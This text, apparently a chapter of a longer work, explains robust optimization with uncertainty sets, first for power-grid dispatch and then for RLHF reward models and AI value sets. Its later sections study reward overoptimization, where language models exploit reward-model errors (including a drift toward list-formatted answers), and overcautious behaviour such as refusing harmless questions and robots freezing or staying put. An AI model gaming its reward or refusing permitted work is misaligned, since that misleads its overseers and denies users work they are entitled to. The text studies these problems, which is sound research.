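The best-known test of the two-stage model used the New England grid. Bertsimas, Litvinov, Sun, Zhao and Zheng published it in 2013, and three of the five worked for the grid's operator, ISO New England. According to the operator's *ISO-NE’s research recognized internationally by INFORMS* (2015), the model improved reliability, cut dispatch costs substantially, and stayed effective as uncertainty increased. This is the operator's assessment of its own team's work, though the team did know the grid well.

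The two-stage model lets the operator choose all of the day's outputs after learning the whole day's demand, a weakness that matters more as wind and storage grow. For example, a battery should be full before a calm evening and empty before a windy one. The model fills it only when the evening will be calm, but a real operator has to decide in the afternoon, before knowing how windy the evening will be. *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Lorca, Sun and colleagues, 2015) requires each output to depend only on what the operator knows at the time, and uses simplified affine rules to keep the problem solvable. In tests on a standard network with 118 connection points, or *buses*, and on a real one with 2,736, this multistage model significantly outperformed both deterministic and two-stage robust commitment on cost and reliability.

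### Sets that follow the wind

Early robust models also treated each hour's errors as unrelated to those of the hour before. This describes wind poorly, because wind tends to stay low once it has dropped. Lorca and Sun replaced these *static* sets with *dynamic uncertainty sets*, in which the range for each period depends on what happened earlier.

Suppose the usual wind speed at this time of day is 6 meters per second, but the current speed is 4. If 90% of any departure from the usual speed remains after ten minutes, the best forecast for that time is 4.2. If the forecast can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, the range is 3.7 to 4.7. If the speed then falls to 3.7, the range for the next ten minutes is about 3.4 to 4.4. A static set would still center that range on the original forecast of about 4.4, so it would leave out the lowest speeds in a long decline.

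For several wind farms, the general form is

departure now = A₁ × (last departure) + ... + A_L × (departure L periods ago) + B × (new errors).

The matrices A₁ to A_L describe how departures persist and spread between farms, and B describes how new errors at neighboring farms are correlated. A budgeted set limits the new errors. Lorca and Sun estimate the matrices from past wind speeds and convert speed to power with a turbine's power curve.

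They tested the sets on dispatch alone, with every conventional station running all the time. The smaller of their two test grids has 14 buses, three conventional stations and four wind farms. The simulation covered 35 days of recorded wind in ten-minute steps. At each step, the model computed a plan for the next hour and a half but carried out only the current decision.

The three stations on this grid have 500 MW of capacity and demand never exceeds 320 MW, but together they can raise their output by only 30 MW in ten minutes. Suppose the wind farms are supplying 150 MW and the available wind power drops to 100 MW. The stations can replace only 30 MW of the lost 50, which leaves a shortage of 20 MW. At $6,000 per MWh, a ten-minute shortage of that size costs $20,000. If the operator had used only 130 MW of the wind and run the stations 20 MW higher, there would have been no shortage. Because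 wind power is free, that precaution costs about $67 every ten minutes at the cheapest station's price, so it is worthwhile if such a drop follows more than about one in 300 ten-minute periods.

The table shows average costs per ten-minute period. The budget is measured in standard deviations of the new errors in wind speed, and a budget of zero means planning for the forecast alone.

| Method | Generation cost | Penalties | Total | Standard deviation of total | Periods with a penalty |
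|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 0 | $682.9 | $88.2 | $771.1 | $1,231 | 1.41% |
| Budget 0.3 | $679.8 | $54.2 | $734.0 | $1,000 | 0.95% |
| Budget 0.5 | $685.4 | $30.6 | $716.0 | $723 | 0.67% |
| Budget 0.7 | $702.4 | $15.8 | $718.2 | $513 | 0.46% |
| Budget 1.0 | $739.8 | $2.4 | $742.2 | $221 | 0.28% |
| Reserve of 2.5% | $683.3 | $86.7 | $770.0 | $1,224 | 1.45% |
| Reserve of 10% | $718.7 | $71.6 | $790.3 | $1,155 | 1.35% |

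A budget of 0.5 had the lowest average cost, 7.1% below the cost of planning for the forecast. Generation cost rose by only 0.4%, while penalties fell by about two-thirds. Budgets below 0.5 had both a higher average cost and a wider spread. Budgets above 0.5 also had a higher average cost, but the cost varied less.

The exact location of the minimum means little. The totals for 0.5 and 0.7 differ by $2.20, and even without protection only about 70 of the 5,040 periods had a penalty. The minimum also depends on the penalty for a shortage, so an operator can't choose the best budget without deciding how bad a blackout is. If all penalties had been 15% higher and the schedules had stayed the same, the two totals would have been equal. With penalties twice as high, 0.7 would have been clearly better than 0.5.

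As in the purchasing tests by Kurtz and van Parys, a set that contains almost none of the data can be large enough. With a budget of half a standard deviation, the set contains only about 1% of the new errors in any period if the errors are normally distributed. But in the worst case, the errors all go in the same harmful direction for eight periods in a row. If departures persisted in full, eight errors of half a standard deviation at one farm would add up to four standard deviations, whereas eight random errors would typically add up to about 2.8.

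The reserve rule did much worse than the robust model. A 10% reserve raised generation cost by 5.2% and cut penalties by 19%, while a budget of 0.7 raised generation cost by 2.9% and cut penalties by 82%. Much of the difference probably comes from how each method prepares for a drop in wind. The robust model searches for damaging changes over the next hour and a half and holds back wind power when the stations couldn't keep up with them. The reserve rule only requires spare capacity in proportion to forecast demand minus wind, and this grid already has plenty of spare capacity.

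Cautious planning saves less when the operator can correct mistakes quickly. In Lorca and Sun's simulations, the robust model saved 7.1% with stations adjusting at their original speed, 21.2% when every station was 25% slower, and 3.7% when every station was 25% faster.

Dynamic sets also did better than static ones. For the same average cost, costs varied least with dynamic sets, more with static sets that linked neighboring wind farms, and most with static sets that treated each farm separately. Some earlier models had limited the total error over the whole planning period, to rule out cases in which errors stay large all day. Tight limits made the static sets perform worse because they restrict how long an error can last, which is a mistake when low wind tends to persist.

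Lorca and Sun then made demand uncertain as well. A moderate set for demand improved the results a little, and a set three times as large made them worse. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) describes a different problem, which also arises in dispatch with wind power. When the uncertain numbers are on the right-hand side of the constraints, changing the budget may have no effect on the solution. For example, if the plan is fixed and each constraint contains just one uncertain number, a budget of one is enough to give that number its worst value, so a larger budget adds nothing. The paper's remedy is to find and remove the parts of the set that provide unneeded protection.

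On the larger test grid, with 118 buses, 54 conventional stations and eight wind farms, the best of the four budgets tried was 1.5, three times the best budget on the small grid. It reduced the average cost by 43%, from $15,061 to $8,528 per period. A real operator would probably save less. Penalties made up more than half of the cost of the unprotected schedule, which incurred them in 7.7% of periods, or about 11 times a day. Any real operator would have added reserves long before penalties became that frequent, but the reported results for this grid include no reserve rule.

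Protection also wastes wind power. At a budget of 1.5, the large grid used 24% less wind power than under the unprotected schedule, and generation cost rose by 15%. Lorca and Sun's cost measure does not include the extra emissions. Storage could reduce this waste, and *Multistage Robust Unit Commitment with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets and Energy Storage* (2016) adds storage to a commitment model with dynamic sets for wind and solar power.

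### Heat and power in Copenhagen

*Commitment and Dispatch of Heat and Power Units* (Zugno, Morales and Madsen, 2015) studies a supplier that must meet a city's heat demand and also sells electricity. The simulated system has two plants that produce both heat and electricity, a backup boiler, and a tank that stores 2,000 MWh of heat. The plant data, heat demand and electricity prices come from the Copenhagen area. The supplier commits the plants a day ahead, when the heat forecast is typically off by about 7%.

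The uncertainty set has two size parameters. One is how far demand in each hour can be from the forecast, in standard deviations. The other is a budget Γ, the number of hours in which it can be that far off. The table shows results for the winter day with the highest demand, with Γ = 2. The last column divides the profit lost relative to the previous row by the reduction in the average shortfall.

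| Width of the range | Average profit | Largest shortfall | Average shortfall | Cost per MWh of shortfall avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | €455,816 | 746 MWh | 69.5 MWh | – |
| 2 | €449,301 | 329 MWh | 7.9 MWh | €106 |
| 2.4 | €443,474 | 127 MWh | 0.5 MWh | €790 |
| 2.8 | €432,708 | 17 MWh | 0.05 MWh | about €23,000 |
| 3.2 | €419,282 | 0 | 0 | about €270,000 |

The first step costs about as much per MWh as the backup boiler's fuel (€102), so it sacrifices little. The last step removes a very small average shortfall at a very high cost. Zugno and colleagues conclude that going much beyond three standard deviations is unnecessary because the shortfalls have disappeared by then.

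This threshold partly reflects the test, which ran the plans on 100 simulated days with normally distributed errors. The largest of 2,400 independent hourly errors is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, so the test contains almost no errors that only a wider set would cover.

They also assumed that errors in different hours were unrelated, but a cold spell could make the forecast too low all day. If demand averages 800 MW and every hour is 7% above the forecast, the supplier needs an extra 1,344 MWh that day. With independent errors of the same typical size, the total would usually be around 270 MWh. A full tank could cover either amount, but one the supplier had partly emptied to take advantage of electricity prices might not. A Γ of 2 would be far too small for a day like this, however wide the range.

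The right width also varied with the season. On the summer day, a width of 2 was enough to eliminate shortfalls, at a cost of 6.3% of profit. A *stochastic* plan, which minimizes average cost over sampled scenarios, eliminated them at a cost of 2.2%, but it still had shortfalls on the other three days. The comparison somewhat favors the stochastic method because the test, like that method, assumed that the supplier knew the whole day's demand when adjusting output.

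Greater caution can change how the supplier uses the plants. On a spring day, raising Γ from 2 to 10 made the supplier run the more expensive but more flexible plant for 24 hours instead of four. In winter, affine rules forced the supplier to run the flexible plant below capacity even though the city needed its heat, because under such a rule a plant that cuts output when demand is low also has to raise it when demand is high. Rules with a kink at zero let the plant handle low demand and the boiler handle high demand, so the plant ran at full output all day.

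### Why operators still rely on margins

ISO New England said in 2015 that it was putting the robust method into practice through its Do Not Exceed project, planned for mid-2016. The project was for dispatching wind farms in real time, not for choosing which stations to start a day ahead.

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, tried robust commitment. In 2013 it built a prototype for its *look-ahead commitment*, which runs every 15 minutes and covers the next three hours. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Applying robust optimization to MISO Look-Ahead commitment*, called the numerical results promising but said challenges remained before practical use. Knueven, Faqiry and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Look-Ahead Commitment*, report that the main difficulty was computation. They describe US operators as still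 using deterministic models and handling uncertainty with reserves, studies of past data and an extra margin called *headroom*.

MISO's next prototype was stochastic. Every 15 minutes, it sampled 200 possible outcomes for wind, demand and exchanges with neighboring grids, and reduced them to 40 weighted scenarios. It fixed only the commitments that couldn't wait another 15 minutes because of a station's notice period. If the commitments still differed between scenarios after ten rounds of calculation, the tool started any station needed in at least one scenario. This fallback was close to a worst-case rule, and on days with reliability problems it worked better than the alternatives the team tried.

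Knueven and colleagues tested the tool on 1,436 problems from 15 real operating days in 2018 and 2019, each with about 1,200 generators. It solved all of them within the 15-minute limit and most within five minutes. On days when the grid was especially stressed, it did significantly better than MISO's deterministic model, usually by reducing violations of transmission and reserve limits at a slightly higher cost. On other days, the two performed about the same.

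These results are less dramatic than Lorca and Sun's, partly because the comparison is fairer. MISO's deterministic model already includes reserves, whereas Lorca and Sun measured their largest savings against schedules without any. The day-ahead market has also already committed most stations, so the new tool has few decisions left to improve. A small test grid also doesn't show whether an algorithm can handle a real market's rules in the time available, which the robust prototype had trouble doing. But the 15 days were chosen to include stressed ones, so the average benefit over a year would probably be smaller.

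Savings in production cost also don't show how much customers pay. *Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (2023) uses realistic New York data to test a model that weighs day-ahead payments against a robust estimate of extra payments when conditions change the next day. The model's uncertainty set follows the main patterns in how demand and wind vary together across locations. In adverse conditions, the model protected consumers from potentially high costs that an operator minimizing only expected production cost could miss.

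In their simulation of a real grid, Knueven and colleagues assumed that operators always follow the tool's advice, although they are free to ignore it. Operators who already start extra stations on difficult days might gain less than the simulation suggests. They might also keep adding their usual margin on top of the tool's and pay twice for the same protection. Researchers would have to watch the tool in use in a control room to find out.

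## Experiments on AI systems trained with uncertain rewards

Developers cannot put a price on the helpfulness of a language model's answers the way researchers who simulate a power grid can price fuel and blackouts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they instead show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choices. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are uncertain data in the objective, so a developer can use an uncertainty set to protect against errors in them.

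### Training on the learned score alone

The usual reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so a lead of one point means 73%. Training then maximizes

average score − β × (KL divergence from the original model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this training. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. If β is 0.5, an answer that scores 2 points too high becomes about 55 times as likely as it should be, relative to the other answers.

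This is the investor's problem of picking the luckiest estimates, with far more candidates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical result, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2023. As training continues, the learned score keeps rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rises and then falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a minimal example with two actions. Ordinary training picks the one with the slightly higher estimated reward, even though that estimate is much more uncertain.

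### Pessimism as a choice of set

The simplest uncertainty set is a list of reward models. Developers train k models on the same data from different random starting points and give each answer the lowest of its k scores. Adding a model can lower this minimum but never raise it, so k determines the size of the set. The minimum can come from a different model for each answer, so the set also contains every reward function that takes each answer's score from one of the k models, much like a box set.

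A softer rule takes the average score and subtracts λ times the variance among the models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it as a worst case. An imagined adversary can replace the distribution of scores with any other, at a cost of c times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case is then

−c × log(average of exp(−r/c)).

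This is close to the average score when c is very large, and it approaches the minimum as c approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus λ times the variance, where λ is 1/(2c).

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 2 and the other two score it 0. The average is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64. With λ = 0.5, the variance rule gives 1.28 and the exact formula gives 1.18. With λ = 5, the variance rule gives −1.6, which is lower than any of the ten scores, while the exact formula gives 0.16. With a large λ, the variance rule can therefore protect against rewards that no mixture of the models would produce.

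Hahami and colleagues suggest setting c equal to the β already used in training, which removes the need to tune λ. But this choice works only if the variance reflects the real uncertainty, and with five models the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

The uncertainty set can also be ellipsoidal. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features and limits the combined squared error in the weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gave the ellipsoidal margin for parcels, turns this limit into a penalty on answers with features that were unusual before training.

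### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment of this kind, using a simulated robot in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The training maps contain 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. A robot that maximizes the written reward may drive through the lava.

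The alternative is to treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. A candidate for the true reward is likely if following the written reward on the training maps would produce good behavior by that candidate's standard. Those maps contain no lava, so candidates that penalize lava heavily are as likely as candidates that ignore it. The robot samples candidates and chooses the path whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest. The size of the uncertainty set depends on how many candidates the robot samples and how competent it assumes the designer to be.

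This robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had only 50 raw measurements of each cell instead of a lava detector. Both robots did much worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target.

The researchers also compared taking the worst candidate reward for a whole path with taking the worst candidate separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar cells, and each of two candidates puts a penalty of 5 on a different cell. The worst-case loss is 5 for the whole path, but 10 when calculated step by step. The stepwise version is more conservative, like a box set, yet it was substantially more reliable in the tests. The researchers think this is because the robot had only a small sample of candidate rewards. To protect a whole path, a single candidate has to penalize every dangerous terrain, whereas the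 stepwise version can use a different candidate for each terrain.

The zero point also mattered, as it did for weighted criteria. If one action has a reward of zero under every candidate, the worst-case rule picks it unless another action has a positive reward under all of them. Measuring rewards relative to typical behavior on the training maps worked best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold along with the lava, but this depends on the exact rule it follows. If the candidate reward functions value the gold at either 10 or 100, a robot using the worst-case rule still goes for it. It may not if it uses a rule that avoids high variance, like the one described in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023).

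### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, applied the list of reward models to language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the *gold* model, stood in for human judges. It labeled 46,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained groups of five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some tests they reversed 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

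They used the small models either to pick the best of 12,500 answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. With 44-million-parameter reward models, using ensembles to pick answers improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The table shows how often, with noisy labels, the gold model scored an answer based on an ensemble higher than one based on a single reward model.

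| Size of reward models | Method | Average of five | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best of 12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best of 12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Much of the benefit in the best-of-12,500 tests came from averaging the reward models' scores, which isn't pessimistic. Subtracting the variance helped more under reinforcement learning, where training moves the language model toward answers on which the reward models disagree. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training on the average score, but by only 20% with a small variance penalty (λ = 0.1).

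The size of the set mattered little within the range tested. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and using five models instead of four helped little. Pessimism also reduced the KL penalty needed to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance, whereas 0.01 was enough with the minimum or the variance rule and barely lowered it.

### Errors that every model shares

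Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

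This disagreement makes an ensemble useful. In a test on summaries, the answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Taking the minimum generally did slightly worse than the other rules.

Some errors appeared in all the models in the ensemble. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training on the ensemble's average score, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the researchers trained for quality. When they trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

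No value of λ can fix this, because the penalty is λ times the disagreement, and the models hardly disagree. Taking the minimum of the five scores doesn't help either if all five are too high. As with the parcels weighed on one faulty scale, averaging reduces the models' separate errors but not the one they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an average of n reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. But the proof assumes that the models are independent approximations of that reward.

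### Too little and too much penalty

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of penalties. Their reward model gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single score. They rate an answer's uncertainty from 0 to 1 by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other answers, and subtract λ times this rating from the mean. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's.

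| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Step at which it peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Average of five minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean minus overlap, λ = 10 | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline without raising the peak much. With λ = 0, the new method did about as well as a single ordinary reward model. With λ = 50, the language model failed to learn a stable way of answering, so the useful range ends somewhere between 10 and 50. Sun and colleagues chose λ by training with different values and comparing the results, but they left the ensembles' variance penalty at 0.5, the value from earlier work. Part of the new method's lead may therefore come from tuning.

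The overlap measure picked out unfamiliar material: it was higher on mathematics, legal questions and foreign-language text than on ordinary chat, while the disagreement within an ensemble was about the same on all of them. But it treats an answer with an extraordinarily high score as fairly certain, because two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 4 points apart overlap by only 0.14. The penalty may therefore be weakest where the reward model's error is largest.

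In two examples from Sun and colleagues, the language model trained on the ordinary reward refused harmless questions, while the one trained with an uncertainty penalty answered them. One might have expected a large penalty to make a model refuse too many requests instead. Presumably, refusing had become a way to earn a high score, and the penalty made it less attractive. But Sun and colleagues compared only the best version of each model, so the examples don't show how refusals change as λ grows.

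### A ball around one reward model

A developer with a single reward model can build a set around its scores. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow the scores of all the possible answers to a prompt to differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total. The worst-case value of a policy is then

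average score − δ × (probability of its most likely answer),

because the most damaging error is to overrate that answer by δ. The team also studied the largest regret over the same set.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with learned scores of 3, 2 and 0.

| Rule | δ = 2 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore uncertainty | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Best worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
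| Smallest largest regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 56%, 39%, 6% |

As δ grows, both robust rules approach equal probabilities, just as a large ball led the investor to equal weights. Equal weights make a reasonable portfolio, but a language model that gave every string of words the same probability would produce gibberish.

The experiment trained a language model with half a billion parameters against a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the gold model. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms, used here without protection against reward errors. Scores are improvements over the original model, averaged over five runs.

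| Method | Highest gold score | Learned score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Average of five minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Worst-case regret, refined version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Protecting the worst-case value did worse here than no protection, and so did the ensembles, although their five members were smaller models than the main reward model. Even the simple regret method did worse. The refined version of that method let δ grow as the language model drifted from its starting point, and spread the correction over several answers.

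Wang and colleagues also prove that if the learned scores rank the answers correctly, the regret rule achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case value rule. That is a weak argument for the regret rule, because when the ranking is correct, ignoring the uncertainty and always giving the top answer is best. The ranking is wrong if the true scores in the example are 1, 2 and 0, which the set with δ = 2 allows. The value rule then earns 1.5, the regret rule 1.25 and the unprotected rule 1.

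The choice of δ relied on information that developers don't normally have. The researchers scored a small sample of answers with both the learned and the gold model and based their first estimate of δ on the difference between the scores. They then tuned the other settings using gold scores on held-out prompts, and tried 20 combinations for the refined version alone. They didn't use the gold model in training, but this tuning gives the refined version an advantage over methods that had fewer settings to try.

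*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead uses sets of data distributions within a given total-variation distance, and applies them both when estimating the reward and when training the language model.

### The gold model is also a model

In most of these experiments, the "true" reward is the score from a larger "gold" reward model. This lets researchers test thousands of answers, but it hides some of the errors that matter most. When the gold model also labels the training data, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, its scores are correct by definition. The smaller reward models can then go wrong because they are small or because the labels are noisy, but not by learning a bias of the human judges, such as a liking for confident answers.

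Related models may also make the same mistakes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three complete models, using far fewer computing resources. But the gold model in that test was a larger version of the same language model, so it might have missed errors that it shared with the reward models.

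Eisenstein and colleagues checked for this with two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, and a general-purpose language model not trained on those preferences. The second judge also rated the ensembles above single models, but it detected more overoptimization than the first. A developer who chose λ or δ with the first judge might therefore choose too small a value.

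Lavaland avoids the problem because the researchers wrote the true reward themselves, but only for a grid with four kinds of terrain. For real assistants, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Detecting a win rate of 52% rather than 50% takes about 2,500 comparisons, so testing 20 set sizes with human judgments would take about 50,000, slightly more than the number of labeled pairs that Coste and colleagues used to train their reward models.

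## How far the lessons carry over to sets of AI values

Designers who give an AI system an admissible value set have to choose its shape and size, as a dispatcher does for a set of possible parcel weights. Some of what operations researchers have learned about this choice is arithmetic and applies to values too, but the rest depends on facts about parcels that may not be true of values.

### One action and 100 concerns

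Suppose an AI system manages a city's roads and is considering a change that affects 100 concerns, such as noise on a particular street or the safety of cyclists. The change helps 60 of them and harms the other 40, each by one unit. The designers' best estimate is that all the concerns matter equally, so they give each a weight of 1, and the change is worth 60 − 40 = 20. But each weight could be wrong by up to a fraction r. The designers let the system make the change only if its value is at least zero for every weighting in the set.

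Under a box set, the worst case lowers the weight of every concern the change helps and raises the weight of every concern it harms. The value is then

60(1 − r) − 40(1 + r) = 20 − 100r,

so the set allows the change only if r is at most 0.20. An ellipsoidal set with a 1% bound on the violation probability needs a margin of 3.03 × √100 × r, or 30.3r, which raises the limit to 0.66. With a budgeted set and a Γ of 24.3, the earlier table's figure for 100 coefficients, the limit is 0.82. Designers who think the weights could be off by half would therefore forbid the change under the box set and allow it under either of the others.

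The table shows how many of the 100 concerns an action has to help if it harms all the rest.

| Possible error r | Box set | Ellipsoidal set | Budgeted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 54 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 58 | 57 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 63 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 66 | 63 |

Once r exceeds 1, weights can be negative, and the box set rules out even an action that helps every concern.

### When the set rules out everything

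With r = 0.3, the road change has a worst-case value of −10 under the box set, and the opposite change has a worst-case value of −50, so the AI system leaves the roads as they are. It may do this even if they are badly arranged. For example, if an existing one-way system helps 45 concerns and harms 55, removing it has an estimated value of 10 but a worst-case value of −20. The AI system therefore keeps an arrangement it would not have introduced.

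Similarly, people often ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) shows that caution combined with uncertainty about which utility function to use can produce this effect.

Physical robots can also get stuck. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary movements. Better forecasts may not fix this, because even a perfect forecast of a dense crowd may leave no gap for the robot if the planner doesn't account for people making way for it. The planner has to include people's responses, just as the inventory model had to let orders respond to demand. Designers of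 a system with uncertain values may be making the same mistake if they ignore people's ability to object in time.

Staying put can be dangerous too. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot in a grid world that has to leave a safe, mapped area to find what it needs. If the penalty for uncertainty is slightly too high, the robot stays in the mapped area while its battery runs down. The road example assumed that doing nothing has a value of zero. If 15 of the 60 concerns would get worse by one unit each without the change, the change is worth 35 more than doing nothing, and the limit on r under the box set rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

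Some ways of defining a set fail whatever the set's size. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) measures a value function's accuracy by the share of possible states of the world that it values correctly. In the paper's railway example, an AI system controls two switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 means a crash. A value function that is right about the first three settings but values the crash at 1 is 75% accurate, and a system that maximizes it will crash the trains.

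The worst-case rule would not help if the set contained every value function that is wrong about at most one setting. For each setting, some function in that set gives it a zero, so all four settings have the same worst-case value and the rule gives no reason to prefer a clear track to a crash. A stricter accuracy requirement would leave only the correct function in the set. Limiting the size of each error would be better. If every value could be off by at most 0.2, the best setting would be worth at least 0.7 and the crash at most 0.2.

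### What a 1% chance means for values

The limits of 0.66 and 0.82 assume that the errors in the weights are independent and average zero. A depot handles thousands of parcels, so an engineer can find out how often they are too heavy. But nobody draws a city's values at random from a population of possible values, so it is unclear what is supposed to happen 1% of the time.

Part of the error may be random. If the designers survey a different group of people about each concern, the sampling errors are independent and the bounds apply to them. The bounds don't cover errors from asking the wrong questions.

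The randomness could also come from the actions. Suppose the estimates are badly wrong, and the correct weight is 1.82 for half the concerns and 0.18 for the other half. An action that helps 60 concerns picked at random and harms the rest would still be harmful less than 1% of the time. But an optimizer looks for actions with a high estimated value, and these tend to help the concerns whose estimated weights are too high, as with the investor's luckiest shares.

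A third reply is to treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do this for an idealized agent that is uncertain about its environment. Given its experience, the agent selects the most probable models of the environment until their combined probability reaches β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward over those models. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before, even one its designers didn't think to forbid.

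The same construction could determine the size of an admissible value set, but its guarantee would depend on the agent's initial beliefs. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the models the agent considers possible. For values, the corresponding assumption would be that the designers gave some weight to the right value function from the start.

### No final weighing

A dispatcher can check estimated parcel weights by weighing the parcels at the end of the day. Cross-validation, conformal prediction and the algorithm of Wang and Dobriban all rely on checks like this. Designers of AI systems have records of what people said they valued, but no correct answers to compare them with.

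An AI system can still ask people for their judgment while it runs. Cohen and Hutter's agent can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person. It does so when its estimate of what the mentor would achieve exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, so even a very cautious agent doesn't have to stop acting. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

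But their agent learns which models to drop by observing its true reward at every step. Without those observations, the set might never become small enough for the agent to stop asking. Designers who use this approach for values should probably expect to need supervisors permanently.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a robot that learns from a person's choices and can then act, do nothing or defer to that person. If the person never makes mistakes and deferring carries no penalty, deferring is always at least as good as acting or doing nothing. If the person does make mistakes, the robot has a reason to defer only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what the person values. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 imperfect choices to learn from, a robot that used a single best estimate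 of the person's values never deferred. This supports keeping a set of value functions, or a distribution over them, even if nobody can check its size.

### Errors with a common source

Errors in values are likely to be correlated. The same people rate many concerns, and one badly worded instruction can affect all their answers, much as the reward models in an ensemble all gave higher scores to lists. If the road change mostly helps drivers at the expense of pedestrians, and the survey reached mostly drivers, this sampling error makes the weights of the 60 helped concerns too high and those of the 40 harmed concerns too low. If the error can shift every weight by the full fraction r, the limit returns to 0.20, and no ellipsoid or budget with the same guarantee can raise it.

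The remedy for parcels, counting sources of error instead of coefficients, also works for sets of AI values if the designers know the sources. Some shared errors are harmless. For example, if everyone exaggerates the importance of every concern by the same proportion, the change still has positive value.

The effect of other shared errors depends on how the action distributes its harms. Suppose there are ten themes of ten concerns each, and each theme has its own independent source of error. With ten sources, Γ is 8.2, as it was for the ten depots. If the change helps every concern in six themes and harms every concern in the other four, its exposure to each source is 10, and the limit on r is 20/82, or 0.24. If it helps six concerns and harms four within every theme, each exposure is only 2, and the set allows the change for any r up to 1. When errors are shared within themes, an action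 that harms whole themes therefore needs much more justification than one that spreads the same harms across themes.

Sources of error may be harder to list for values than for parcels. The depot manager can count the scales, but a bias that everyone shares, including the designers, may not be on anyone's list.

### The scale problem

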